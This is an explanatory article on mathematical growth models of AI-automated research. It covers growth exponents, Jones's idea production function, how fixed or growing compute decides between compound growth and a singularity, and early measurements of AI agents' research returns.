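# Compound growth or a singularity: how compute scaling decides the outcome in models of AI-automated research

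## What separates compound growth from a singularity?

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then do more of the work of building the next ones. Partial forms already exist. AI systems have designed a faster way to multiply matrices, helped write the code of new AI systems and helped run experiments to improve them (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Nobody yet knows how the process behaves once AI does most of the research, but economists and AI researchers study the question with small mathematical models. Progress might step up to a faster but constant percentage rate, like savings moved to an account that pays more interest. This is compound, or exponential, growth. Or each advance might shorten the wait for the next, so that the percentage rate itself keeps climbing. That can lead to a singularity, a finite date at which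 the modelled quantity would become infinite.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good described a feedback loop but didn't specify how strong it was. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other ingredient of research runs short.

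### The growth exponent

Let A stand for the level of a technology. The simplest model of feedback ties the rate at which A improves to the level it has already reached:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k A^{p}$$

The constant k scales the rate of improvement. The power p, here called the growth exponent, measures the strength of the feedback: when A doubles, the rate of improvement rises by a factor of $2^p$. (Ord writes this exponent as r, which other papers use for a different quantity.) Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, $kA^{p-1}$. The outcome depends on whether that rate falls, stays constant or rises as A grows.

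If A starts at 1 and p differs from 1, the solution is

$$A(t) = \left[1 + (1-p)\,k\,t\right]^{1/(1-p)}$$

With p below 1, the bracket grows steadily and A is a positive power of it, so A grows linearly for p = 0 and quadratically for p = ½. The percentage growth rate falls towards zero, which Cunningham and colleagues call "fizzling out", although A still rises without limit. At p = 1, the formula becomes the exponential $A = e^{kt}$. With p above 1, the bracket shrinks and reaches zero at time $1/((p-1)k)$. A is now the bracket raised to a negative power, so it becomes infinite at that moment. The curve is a hyperbola, which is why this is called hyperbolic growth.

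Suppose that A grows at an initial continuous rate of 0.693 a year, the natural logarithm of 2, so that at a constant rate it would double every year. Three nearby exponents then give these levels of A:

| Years elapsed | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 8 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 32 | 368 |
| 7 | 30 | 128 | 44 million |

The singularity for p = 1.2 falls at about 7.2 years because infinitely many doublings fit into that time. The first doubling takes 0.93 years and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, and intervals that shrink by a fixed proportion have a finite sum. With p = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so the sum has no limit.

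The top row shows that the three curves are still within about 10% of one another after a year, so it would be hard to tell from a year of noisy data which one the world was on. The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to the exponent. From the same start, it is 29 years away if p = 1.05 and 144 years away if p = 1.01. An exponent above 1 therefore describes the shape of the curve, but is not by itself a reason to expect anything dramatic soon.

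A power of A is also a convenient assumption, and a real feedback loop need not follow one. Some other equations produce growth faster than any exponential that still never reaches infinity.

### Reading the infinity

Hardly anyone takes the infinite value literally, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field does. The usual view is that the equation stops matching reality before the predicted date of the singularity, because of a physical limit, a shortage, or a drag that was too small to notice earlier. Physicists similarly treat singularities in their models as signs that the theory must fail there and some unmodelled effect must take over. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) add in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that frictions in finite natural systems typically turn such growth into an S-curve long before the singularity, and that nobody knows at what point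 automated AI research would start to slow.

The same caution applies to exponentials, which also flatten out eventually, and it does not make the hyperbola useless. If the p = 1.2 case has a hard ceiling at a million times the starting level, the curve reaches it after 6.8 years, about five and a half months before the predicted singularity. The model would have correctly predicted the millionfold rise, even though growth stopped there instead of continuing to infinity.

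World population is history's one long example of roughly hyperbolic growth, and that growth eventually broke down. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that more people produce more ideas and that, for most of the past, the level of technology limited how many people could live. Better technology then allows more people, who improve technology further. The model predicts that the growth rate of population will be proportional to its level, which is p = 2 in the notation above, and Kremer found that pattern over most of history. He also found that, among societies with no contact with one another, those that began with more people had faster technological change. But the loop depended on prosperity leading to larger populations. In the twentieth century richer families had fewer children, and world population growth slowed from the 1960s on, departing from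 the hyperbolic pattern when there were several billion people.

### Where the exponent comes from

Kremer's loop ran through the number of people available to have ideas. The standard way to write that dependence down comes from the economist Charles Jones. Earlier growth models had implied that a larger research effort would bring a permanently higher growth rate, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this. His alternative rests on an idea production function, an equation for how fast new ideas arrive:

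$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) their basic productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the percentage by which the output of ideas rises when 1% more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the output of ideas if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5. λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

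The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For a given workforce, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by $2^\beta$, which is two if β is 1 and eight if β is 3. If β is between 0 and 1, old discoveries can still help with new ones. The absolute size of each year's improvement then grows with A, but too slowly to keep the percentage growth rate from falling.

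If the workforce is fixed, Jones's equation reduces to the simple one, with p = 1 − β. Any positive β makes this exponent less than 1, so a fixed staff of human researchers produces neither a singularity nor steady compound growth.

Fully endogenous growth models, in which a constant research effort sustains a constant growth rate, assume that beta is zero. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption across industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that research effort was rising steeply nearly everywhere while research productivity fell. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

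Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, converts such findings into values of beta. Chip density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year while research effort rose eighteenfold. If beta were zero, the growth rate would have risen eighteenfold too. Steady growth instead implies a beta of about 0.2, which with a constant workforce gives a growth exponent of 0.8, the left-hand column of the table. For the United States economy as a whole, where productivity growth has been flat or falling while the number of researchers rose, Jones gets a beta of about 3 (taking λ to be 1). At that value, even the absolute improvements shrink as A rises.

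### How human research has sustained compound growth

Chip density grew exponentially for decades all the same, because the industry kept adding researchers. In Jones's equation the percentage growth rate of A is $\delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$. It stays constant when the gain from a larger workforce exactly offsets the loss from scarcer ideas. If the workforce grows at rate n and technology at rate g, the offset requires λn = βg, or

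$$g = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, n$$

The balance is also self-correcting. If technology grows above this rate, ideas become scarce faster than new researchers arrive, so growth slows. If technology grows below it, the expanding workforce brings growth back up.

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the long-run percentage gain in technology for each 1% of growth in research effort. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic literature, gives a ratio of about 1/3 for the economy as a whole and about 5 for semiconductors. At 1/3, a research workforce growing by 3% a year sustains technological growth of 1% a year. The semiconductor figure follows from an eighteenfold rise in research effort over four or five decades, which is growth of 6 or 7% a year, while chip density grew by 35% a year, roughly five times as fast.

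These estimates are uncertain. The semiconductor figure assumes that the industry did not benefit from advances elsewhere. If it did, its own researchers contributed less and the true return is lower. The economy-wide figure may be too low, because the average ability of researchers probably fell as research absorbed a larger share of the population. Trammell and Korinek cite work that corrects for this and arrives at about 3/5. A more serious problem is that steady growth with a growing workforce reveals only the ratio of lambda to beta, so both could be large or both very small. Some growth theorists defend the extreme case, in which ideas are not getting harder to find at all and the extra researchers added almost nothing because research cannot be done in parallel. Both possibilities fit the past, but they imply different effects from a sudden, large increase in the number of researchers.

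Jones thinks better researchers are unlikely to substitute for more researchers over the long run. If a year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, twenty years of schooling raise productivity only once, because the next generation gets the same twenty years and is no better than the last. By Jones's accounting, population growth explains only about a fifth of American economic growth since 1950, and most of the rest comes from one-time gains from more education, a better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research. But each of these has a ceiling, and once they reach it, the only source of growth left in the formula is growth in the number of people.

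Historical exponential growth is poor evidence that the growth exponent equals 1. Economists call that value a knife-edge because even a tiny departure in either direction eventually changes the shape of the curve. Compound growth is far more common than it would be if it required an exponent of exactly 1. Jones explains this by proposing that the exponent is below 1 while something outside the equation, usually the workforce, grows at a constant rate.

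### What grows when the technology is AI

In AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the computing power, or compute, needed to train a system to a given level of capability, so doubling A halves the compute needed. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between then and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match its performance at predicting text by a factor of 700, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

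Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, or the amount of physical compute that older algorithms would have needed to do the same job. Genewein and colleagues break its recent growth into three yearly increases: 1.5-fold in compute per dollar, 2.5-fold in spending and 3-fold in algorithmic efficiency. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to a tenfold increase a year, with wide uncertainty about each factor.

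Halving the cost of running a system does not make it smarter, and Ord remarks that models in which A measures efficiency describe an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. Measuring efficiency does have an advantage, because efficiency, unlike intelligence, has a unit that everyone accepts.

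AI research uses compute in three ways. Training compute produces a model and, together with the algorithms, determines how capable it is. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, for instance by training small models to see whether a new method works, and AI companies often devote a large part of their machines to it. Inference compute runs finished models, so it limits how many AI researchers can work at once. By a conservative estimate in Genewein and colleagues, the algorithms for running openly released models have improved about threefold a year. The same chips can therefore run a growing number of AI researchers, and the L in Jones's equation would rise with A, as population rose with technology in Kremer's.

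## What does automating research do when compute is fixed, and when it grows steadily?

A company that wants more human researchers has to hire and train them. Once AI systems do the research, the company can get more researchers by adding chips or by using algorithms that run each AI researcher on less compute. The AI researchers can find those algorithms themselves.

### Replacing human labour with AI labour

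Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that each running copy contributes as much as one human researcher. Let C be the compute that runs them, in units such that one unit runs one researcher when A is 1. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same machines run twice as many researchers. The workforce is therefore compute times efficiency:

$$L = CA$$

Putting this into Jones's idea production function gives

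$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Automating research changes the growth exponent from 1 − β, its value with a fixed human staff, to 1 + λ − β. Cunningham and colleagues describe a sum of this kind as two parallel feedback loops. Existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find, which contributes 1 − β, and better algorithms enlarge the workforce, which contributes λ.

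How much the extra λ matters depends on the field. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, as Jones inferred for computer chips, automation would raise the exponent from 0.8 to 1.8, well into the range that produces a singularity. If β is instead 3, as estimated for the American economy as a whole, the exponent would rise only from −2 to −1, and progress would still slow down. Trammell and Korinek therefore conclude that, at the economy-wide estimate, automating research alone would not sustain even exponential growth with a constant population.

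The AI workforce could be very large from the start. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, while the leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low. Trammell and Korinek start from an estimate of how many computations the human brain performs. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, all the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Both calculations assume expert-level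 AI and estimate only how many copies the chips could run.

The equation L = CA fits best if A measures inference efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to run a system of given ability. Progress in training efficiency gives a company better AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that such gains raise the effective number of researchers in proportion, but call this assumption "potentially questionable". It may be too cautious if many mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius, because a gain in ability would then be worth more than a proportional gain in numbers.

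### From chips to software

Ord traces the substitution to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec, in 1999 and 2003. Both wrote equations for hardware in which AI researchers take over the work of improving chips and then run faster on the improved chips. In Solomonoff's version, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before.

Economists came to it through the theory of capital. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, consider what happens once machines replace people in every research task. The output of ideas then depends on the stock of machines, K, instead of the number of scientists:

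$$\frac{dA}{dt} = K A^{\phi}$$

In the notation used here, the exponent φ (phi) is 1 − β, and λ is 1. If K rose in step with A, the growth exponent would be 1 + φ, and any positive φ would produce a singularity. In the full model, K lags behind because the economy has to save to build machines. The three economists prove that the singularity still occurs despite the lag, because the growth rate of A eventually rises at least as fast as A to the power φ/2. Since λ is 1, their condition that φ is above 0 is the same as β being below λ.

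In that model, the number of machines grows because a richer economy buys more of them. In the version for AI software, each machine does more research because its algorithms improve, so the loop can run without new chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, treat this as one loop in a network of research sectors.

The single equation for software makes several simplifications, and three of them make the loop look stronger than it would be in practice. It doesn't count experiments as separate from the researchers' own thinking, it includes no tasks that still need a person, and it assumes every improvement is put to use at once, although Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. The equation also assumes that chips arrive at a preset rate, which makes the loop look weaker, because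 AI companies could spend their revenue on more of them. It may also understate the loop by assuming that AI copies duplicate one another's work as much as human researchers do. Trammell and Korinek suggest that large, well-integrated AI systems could suffer less from duplication than separate human brains do.

### Three outcomes with fixed compute

Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

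$$g_A = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

With fixed compute, only the last factor can change. A 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to the workforce, which raises the growth rate by λ%. It also makes new ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%.

If λ is greater than β, every improvement speeds up the next and the model reaches a singularity. If λ equals β, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If λ is less than β, the growth rate falls as A rises, and the solution is

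$$A(t) = \left[1 + (\beta-\lambda)kt\right]^{1/(\beta-\lambda)}$$

where A starts at 1 and k is the initial growth rate. After a while A grows as time raised to the power 1/(β − λ). With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, that is the square of time. If the gap between β and λ is only 0.1, it is the tenth power, which is hard to tell from an exponential for years. Starting from one doubling a year, the growth rate would take about 14 years to fall by half.

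The condition for a singularity, λ > β, means that the return to research, λ/β, exceeds 1. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes this return as the number of times the technology doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If the technology doubles more than once, the AI workforce more than doubles too, and the next doubling comes sooner.

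Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. (A λ above 1 means that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, whereas in Jones's theory λ is at most 1.) Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace would take about five weeks. By the same arithmetic, the infinitely many remaining doublings would fit into the following two months, so the example is of little use beyond the first tenfold acceleration.

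Chan and colleagues expect the return to research to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches physical and computational limits, but they don't know how much progress would come first. Progress in a field could therefore accelerate for a while and then slow down, even with compute fixed.

### The jump at the start

The growth exponent determines whether progress speeds up after automation, but not how fast progress is on the day automation is complete. If the workforce suddenly becomes M times larger, the growth rate jumps by a factor of $M^{\lambda}$, whether or not λ exceeds β.

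If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, which is below the threshold, and A was doubling every year before a hundredfold larger AI workforce took over, progress becomes ten times faster. With compute fixed, it then slows as ideas get scarcer, and returns to its old pace once A has risen a hundredfold. That rise takes 2.6 years, compared with 6.6 years at the old pace. After that, progress is slower than it was before automation.

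A bigger jump makes the burst much faster. Going from 2,000 human researchers to the 20 million AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' central estimate, a ten-thousandfold increase, would compress the same 6.6 years of progress into about three months. Real automation would probably arrive more gradually, and nobody has tested these exponents on a jump of that size. But the arithmetic shows that progress can be very fast for a time even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain it.

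### A software-only intelligence explosion

Researchers study the fixed-compute case partly because software can improve much faster than hardware. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but factories have to make better chips before anyone can use them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines a software intelligence explosion as one that happens on constant hardware, driven only by better algorithms, data, training methods and the like. The paper holds hardware constant to test whether the software loop is strong enough by itself, not as a forecast, and notes that growing hardware would make an explosion even more likely.

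The answer also matters for policy, because many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or requiring safety tests for systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute. If software alone could drive an explosion, dangerous abilities could appear on hardware that regulators had already counted, and compute thresholds would soon be out of date.

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Both papers distinguish an explosion from self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate of AI progress rises without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. In the simple equation, self-sustaining acceleration requires only that λ > β.

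Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion in their sense. It is not sufficient, since with a growth exponent of 1.01 hardly anyone would notice the acceleration for decades. It is necessary only if we leave out the initial jump, since the ten-thousandfold jump above compresses years of progress into months even with λ well below β. How fast progress gets is therefore a separate question from whether it keeps speeding up unaided.

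### What steady compute growth changes

Chips have not stood still. Let g now be the growth rate of compute, supplied from outside at a steady pace. This changes the character of two of the three outcomes and the timing of the other:

| | Fixed compute | Compute growing steadily at rate g |
|---|---|---|
| λ < β | A grows as a power of time | A grows exponentially |
| λ = β | A grows exponentially | A outgrows every exponential, with no singularity |
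| λ > β | Singularity | Singularity at an earlier date |

Below the threshold, the long-run growth rate follows from the rule for human research. A steadily growing workforce produces technological growth of λ/β times its own growth rate. The AI workforce, CA, grows at rate g + g_A, so

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}(g + g_A) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta-\lambda}\, g$$

The feedback multiplies the effect of compute growth. Suppose λ/β is 0.5 and compute grows by 1%. The workforce grows by 1%, which eventually raises efficiency by 0.5%. That gain enlarges the workforce by another 0.5%, which raises efficiency by a further 0.25%, and so on. The efficiency gains (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on) add up to 1%. The series has a finite sum only if λ/β is below 1, so steady exponential growth is impossible when λ/β is 1 or more.

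Trammell and Korinek derive the same formula for an economy in which machines do the research and population is the input that grows from outside. At the economy-wide return of 1/3, automation raises long-run technological growth from one third of the rate of population growth to one half of it, a modest change. The effect becomes much larger as the return approaches 1:

| Return to research (λ/β) | Growth of A, human researchers growing at rate g | Growth of A, AI researchers on compute growing at rate g | Growth of the AI workforce |
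|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5g | 1g | 2g |
| 0.8 | 0.8g | 4g | 5g |
| 0.9 | 0.9g | 9g | 10g |

Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing capacity of the world's stock of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, or about 2.3-fold growth a year. If that continued and research received a constant share, a return of 0.5 would mean that algorithmic efficiency also grew 2.3-fold a year and the number of AI researchers 5.3-fold. The multipliers in the table apply to continuous growth rates, so the multiplier of four at a return of 0.8 means raising the yearly factor to the fourth power. Algorithmic efficiency would then grow about 28-fold a year, doubling every two and a half months. At a return of 0.9, it would grow about 1,800-fold a year, doubling about every five weeks.

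The first of these results is surprisingly slow. Algorithmic efficiency has recently improved by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year with people doing most of the research, so at a return of 0.5, complete automation would lead to an initial burst and then slightly slower progress than today's. But a return that low may not fit the record, because human research could have produced 2.5-fold growth only if research effort had grown more than sixfold a year. The number of researchers has grown far more slowly than that, although the compute they use for experiments may have made up part of the difference.

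### Why exponential growth becomes stable

With fixed compute, exponential growth is a knife-edge that requires λ to equal β exactly. With steadily growing compute, any λ below β produces it. The equation for the growth rate itself shows why:

$$\frac{dg_A}{dt} = g_A\left[\lambda g - (\beta-\lambda)\,g_A\right]$$

Growing compute raises the growth rate of A at a constant proportional rate, λg. Scarcer ideas lower it, and the effect is stronger the faster A grows. The growth rate therefore settles where the two effects cancel, as it did with Jones's growing human workforce.

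A's growth can take several years to return to its long-run rate. Suppose compute grows 2.3-fold a year, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, and automation begins with a jump in A's growth to ten times the long-run rate. A is still growing at 2.5 times the long-run rate after one year, 1.6 times after two and 1.35 times after three. The jump doesn't change the long-run growth rate, but it leaves A permanently a hundred times higher than it would otherwise have been.

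Below the threshold, then, the growth of compute determines how fast A grows, and automation multiplies that rate. In the long run, A is proportional to compute raised to the power λ/(β − λ). Improving the researchers' basic productivity, δ, raises the level of A once but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

### Above the threshold, an earlier date

If λ exceeds β, A reaches infinity with or without new chips, but with growing compute each year contains more research than the last. When λ is 1, a year with ten times the compute brings the singularity as much nearer as ten years would have done on the original machines. If T₀ is the waiting time with fixed compute, the waiting time with growing compute is

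$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + \lambda g T_0)}{\lambda g}$$

The logarithm shortens long waits far more than short ones. The table uses λ = 1, an initial rate of one doubling of A per year, and the 2.3-fold yearly growth in chips.

| Growth exponent | Years to singularity, fixed compute | Years to singularity, growing compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.05 | 29 | 3.9 |
| 1.01 | 144 | 5.8 |

If chips kept multiplying at the recent rate, even a return to research only just above 1 would matter within a few years.

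When λ equals β, the growth rate of A is proportional to $C^{\lambda}$, so it rises exponentially. From the same start, A would be about five billion times its initial level after four years, but it would never become infinite. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this pattern, in which growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date, a "Type I" growth explosion. They call a singularity "Type II".

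Growing compute also makes it harder to tell from early data which side of the threshold a field is on. With exponents of 0.99, 1 and 1.01, and the other assumptions unchanged, A would rise 33-fold, 35-fold and 38-fold in two years, and all three curves would be bending sharply upwards. Only the exponent of 1.01 leads to a singularity, while growth with an exponent of 0.99 eventually becomes exponential.

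### If compute growth slows

Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of electric power or capital, or the size of the economy, may eventually limit compute growth. Trammell and Korinek think compute can grow considerably before then, since information processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American GDP. In the very long run, though, their model with a return below 1 still requires a growing number of people to build the chips.

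Below the threshold, slower growth in compute reduces the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency proportionally, so halving g also halves the growth rate of A. The higher the return, the more percentage points of efficiency growth are lost. At a return of 0.9, each percentage point lost from compute growth lowers efficiency growth by nine points.

If compute stops growing, A goes back to growing as a power of time. Starting from the long-run rate, its growth rate halves after 1/(λg) years, where g is the rate at which compute had been growing. If compute had been growing 2.3-fold a year, that is 2.4 years for λ = 0.5 and 1.2 years for λ = 1. For a given λ, the halving time doesn't depend on the ratio λ/β, so a ninefold multiplier fades as quickly as a onefold one. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, algorithmic efficiency grows by 130% a year before compute stops growing and by about 17% a year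 ten years later.

Above the threshold, a halt in compute growth delays the singularity but does not prevent it, provided the return to research stays the same. That return might fall, however. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of it come from a period of rapid compute growth, so some of the gains counted as software progress may have depended on having more compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought large improvements at high levels of training compute and fairly small ones at low levels. If many advances are like that, λ/β would be lower with fixed or slowly growing compute than the historical data suggest, and a loop that was above the threshold while compute was growing rapidly could drop below it when that growth stopped.

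## How much extra research does extra compute buy?

In the equation L = CA, every doubling of effective compute doubles the research workforce. A company could use that doubling to run twice as many copies of its existing AI researchers, or to train a more capable model and run that instead. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, a 2025 blog post on Windows on Theory, splits AI labour into the number of workers and their quality, and tentatively assumes that both double every year. If quality stayed fixed, the number could rise about tenfold a year, because the cost of running a model of given quality has fallen about that fast. Genewein and colleagues point out that more advanced systems might need much more compute to run, which would leave less for running extra copies.

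### More copies of the same researcher

Ord's "efficiency explosion" is growth only in the number of AI copies, and he suggests "labour explosion" as a more precise name. He thinks such models give a lower bound on progress, but this assumes that the millionth copy adds as much research as the equation implies. If it adds less, a model that counts only copies could overstate progress.

The paper *Rebooting the singularity* assumes by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that two copies of one model lack the different training and ideas that two human researchers bring to a problem, and that doubling a model's thinking time doesn't make its answers twice as good. The reply was that copies would work on many tasks in parallel instead of all trying to improve one answer. A laboratory that could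 duplicate its best engineer also wouldn't have to hire less and less talented people, and the duplicates could retrain and specialise. The commenter accepted this for a few duplicates, but expected a large company staffed by them to entrench one person's blind spots.

In Jones's equation, this is a disagreement about λ. Shared blind spots would lower λ by making copies duplicate one another's work, while λ would be higher if copies coordinated better, as Trammell and Korinek suggest. Whatever its value, a constant λ means that each doubling of the workforce raises output by the same percentage. Experience with current AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) suggests that their returns diminish faster than that.

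Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&amp;D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. Let h be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. If a company spends $x_H$ on people and $x_A$ on agents, who find improvements at rates $r_H$ and $r_A$ per dollar, the share still undiscovered is

$$h\,e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-h)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

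Spending on agents shrinks only the first term. Suppose that 30% of the improvements are within agents' reach and that agents find those ten times faster per dollar than people do. The company does best to run agents until they have found 22% of all improvements, then switch to people. If it doubled the agents' budget instead, they would find 28%, and a second doubling would bring them almost to their limit of 30%. Agents could find the rest only if they were more capable, with a larger h. Cunningham and Shetty write that one agent can be as good as one human, but "two agents are not as good as two humans."

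### What agents have found so far

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) estimates, mainly from interviews with two prolific contributors, that each further 1% gain takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly 2,500 dollars. METR then ran agents on the same problem and looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people would have achieved as much as the agents. After METR had spent more than 10,000 dollars, the horizon was between zero and 3,000 dollars, depending on the model. The best agents' progress was equivalent to a human gain of only a little over 1%.

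The choice of model made more difference than extra spending. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR measured them again, so more runs of GPT-5 would probably have produced only more noise. The later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements before their progress levelled off. Cunningham and colleagues take these curves as a sign that the feedback through extra inference compute is currently weak.

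The test covers a single problem, which the models worked on without human help. METR doesn't know whether the developers had trained their models on it, which would distort the result. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. A better set-up could have been much cheaper, although METR doubts that it would have raised the final gain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out newer models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

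Other examples from early 2026 show a similar pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 of them worked, and together they cut training time by 11%. Most were adjustments to existing settings. A single new optimiser (the rule by which a model's parameters change during training) that people had devised for the NanoGPT contest cut the time by 21% and later spread to much larger models. Cunningham and Shetty give two rough estimates of how much progress agents could make on such problems by March 2026: as much as a professional makes in about a week, or in about a month. To get further, an agent needed a stronger model or better supporting software.

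This limit applies to agents that can't yet find everything people can. METR expects agents' returns to eventually stop diminishing faster than human ones, at which point spending on copies would resemble spending on staff. The equation L = CA describes that stage. How soon it arrives depends on capability, which Cunningham and Shetty measure by the length of task an agent can complete. Their condition for explosive growth is that each doubling of that length improves the agent's research enough to produce more than one doubling in the next generation.

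### What training compute buys

The standard evidence on how compute improves a model comes from scaling laws. These are formulas fitted to many training runs, and in their usual form a model's error E falls as a power of its training compute T:

$$E = E_{\min} + aT^{-\alpha}$$

$E_{\min}$ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and α are constants that researchers estimate. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove 11% of the error above $E_{\min}$, and halving that error would take about a million times the compute. Each further cut of the same percentage requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, although simple versions sometimes break down.

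We can't work out from these laws how much research a model can do. A small reduction in error might leave an AI researcher about as useful as before, or might let it finish projects it used to fail at. Genewein and colleagues conclude that if effective compute keeps growing exponentially, capabilities could grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between.

### From efficiency to research, link by link

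Cunningham and colleagues describe each step from better algorithms to more research with an elasticity, the percentage effect of a 1% change. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one score. The score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. They define capability, Q, as the exponential of this score, so one more point multiplies Q by about 2.7, and 1% more training compute raises Q by about 6.5%. If gains in algorithmic efficiency are equivalent to more compute, a 1% gain in efficiency also raises Q by about 6.5%.

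The second link is from capability to research labour. With C for the compute that runs the AI researchers, their effective number is

$$N = C Q^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ (gamma) describes how well capability substitutes for copies. Earlier work on the trade-off between training and inference implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, gaining one ECI point is equivalent to having 16 to 35% more copies.

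Multiplying the first two links gives a number between about 1 and 2, so ten times the training compute would be worth about as much as 9 to 90 times the inference compute. The choice of the exponential doesn't affect this result, because a different scale for capability would change 6.5 and γ in opposite directions and leave their product unchanged. Chan and colleagues assume that progress in training efficiency raises the effective workforce in proportion, which is at the cautious end of this range.

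AI labour is only one input to research, alongside people and experiments. The third link is therefore the share of research spending that goes on running AI, s. If a company divides its budget well, the last dollar spent on each input brings the same progress. When AI inference takes 20% of the budget, 1% more effective AI labour then raises total research effort by about 0.2%. With all three links, and with only this capability channel operating, the loop sustains itself if

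$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times 6.5 \times \gamma \times s > 1$$

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research, λ/β, to 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. They don't solve for s, but their figures imply that with γ = 0.3, AI inference would have to take 51% of research spending for the loop to sustain itself. With γ = 0.15, it would have to take 103%, so the loop would fall slightly short even if AI inference were the only input.

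If each efficiency gain also let the company run proportionally more copies, and those copies were as useful as the equation assumes, the required share would fall to between 34 and 51%. The NanoGPT results suggest the reduction may be smaller. A higher return to research would also lower the required share. With a return of 1.5, the share would be between 34 and 68% through the capability channel alone.

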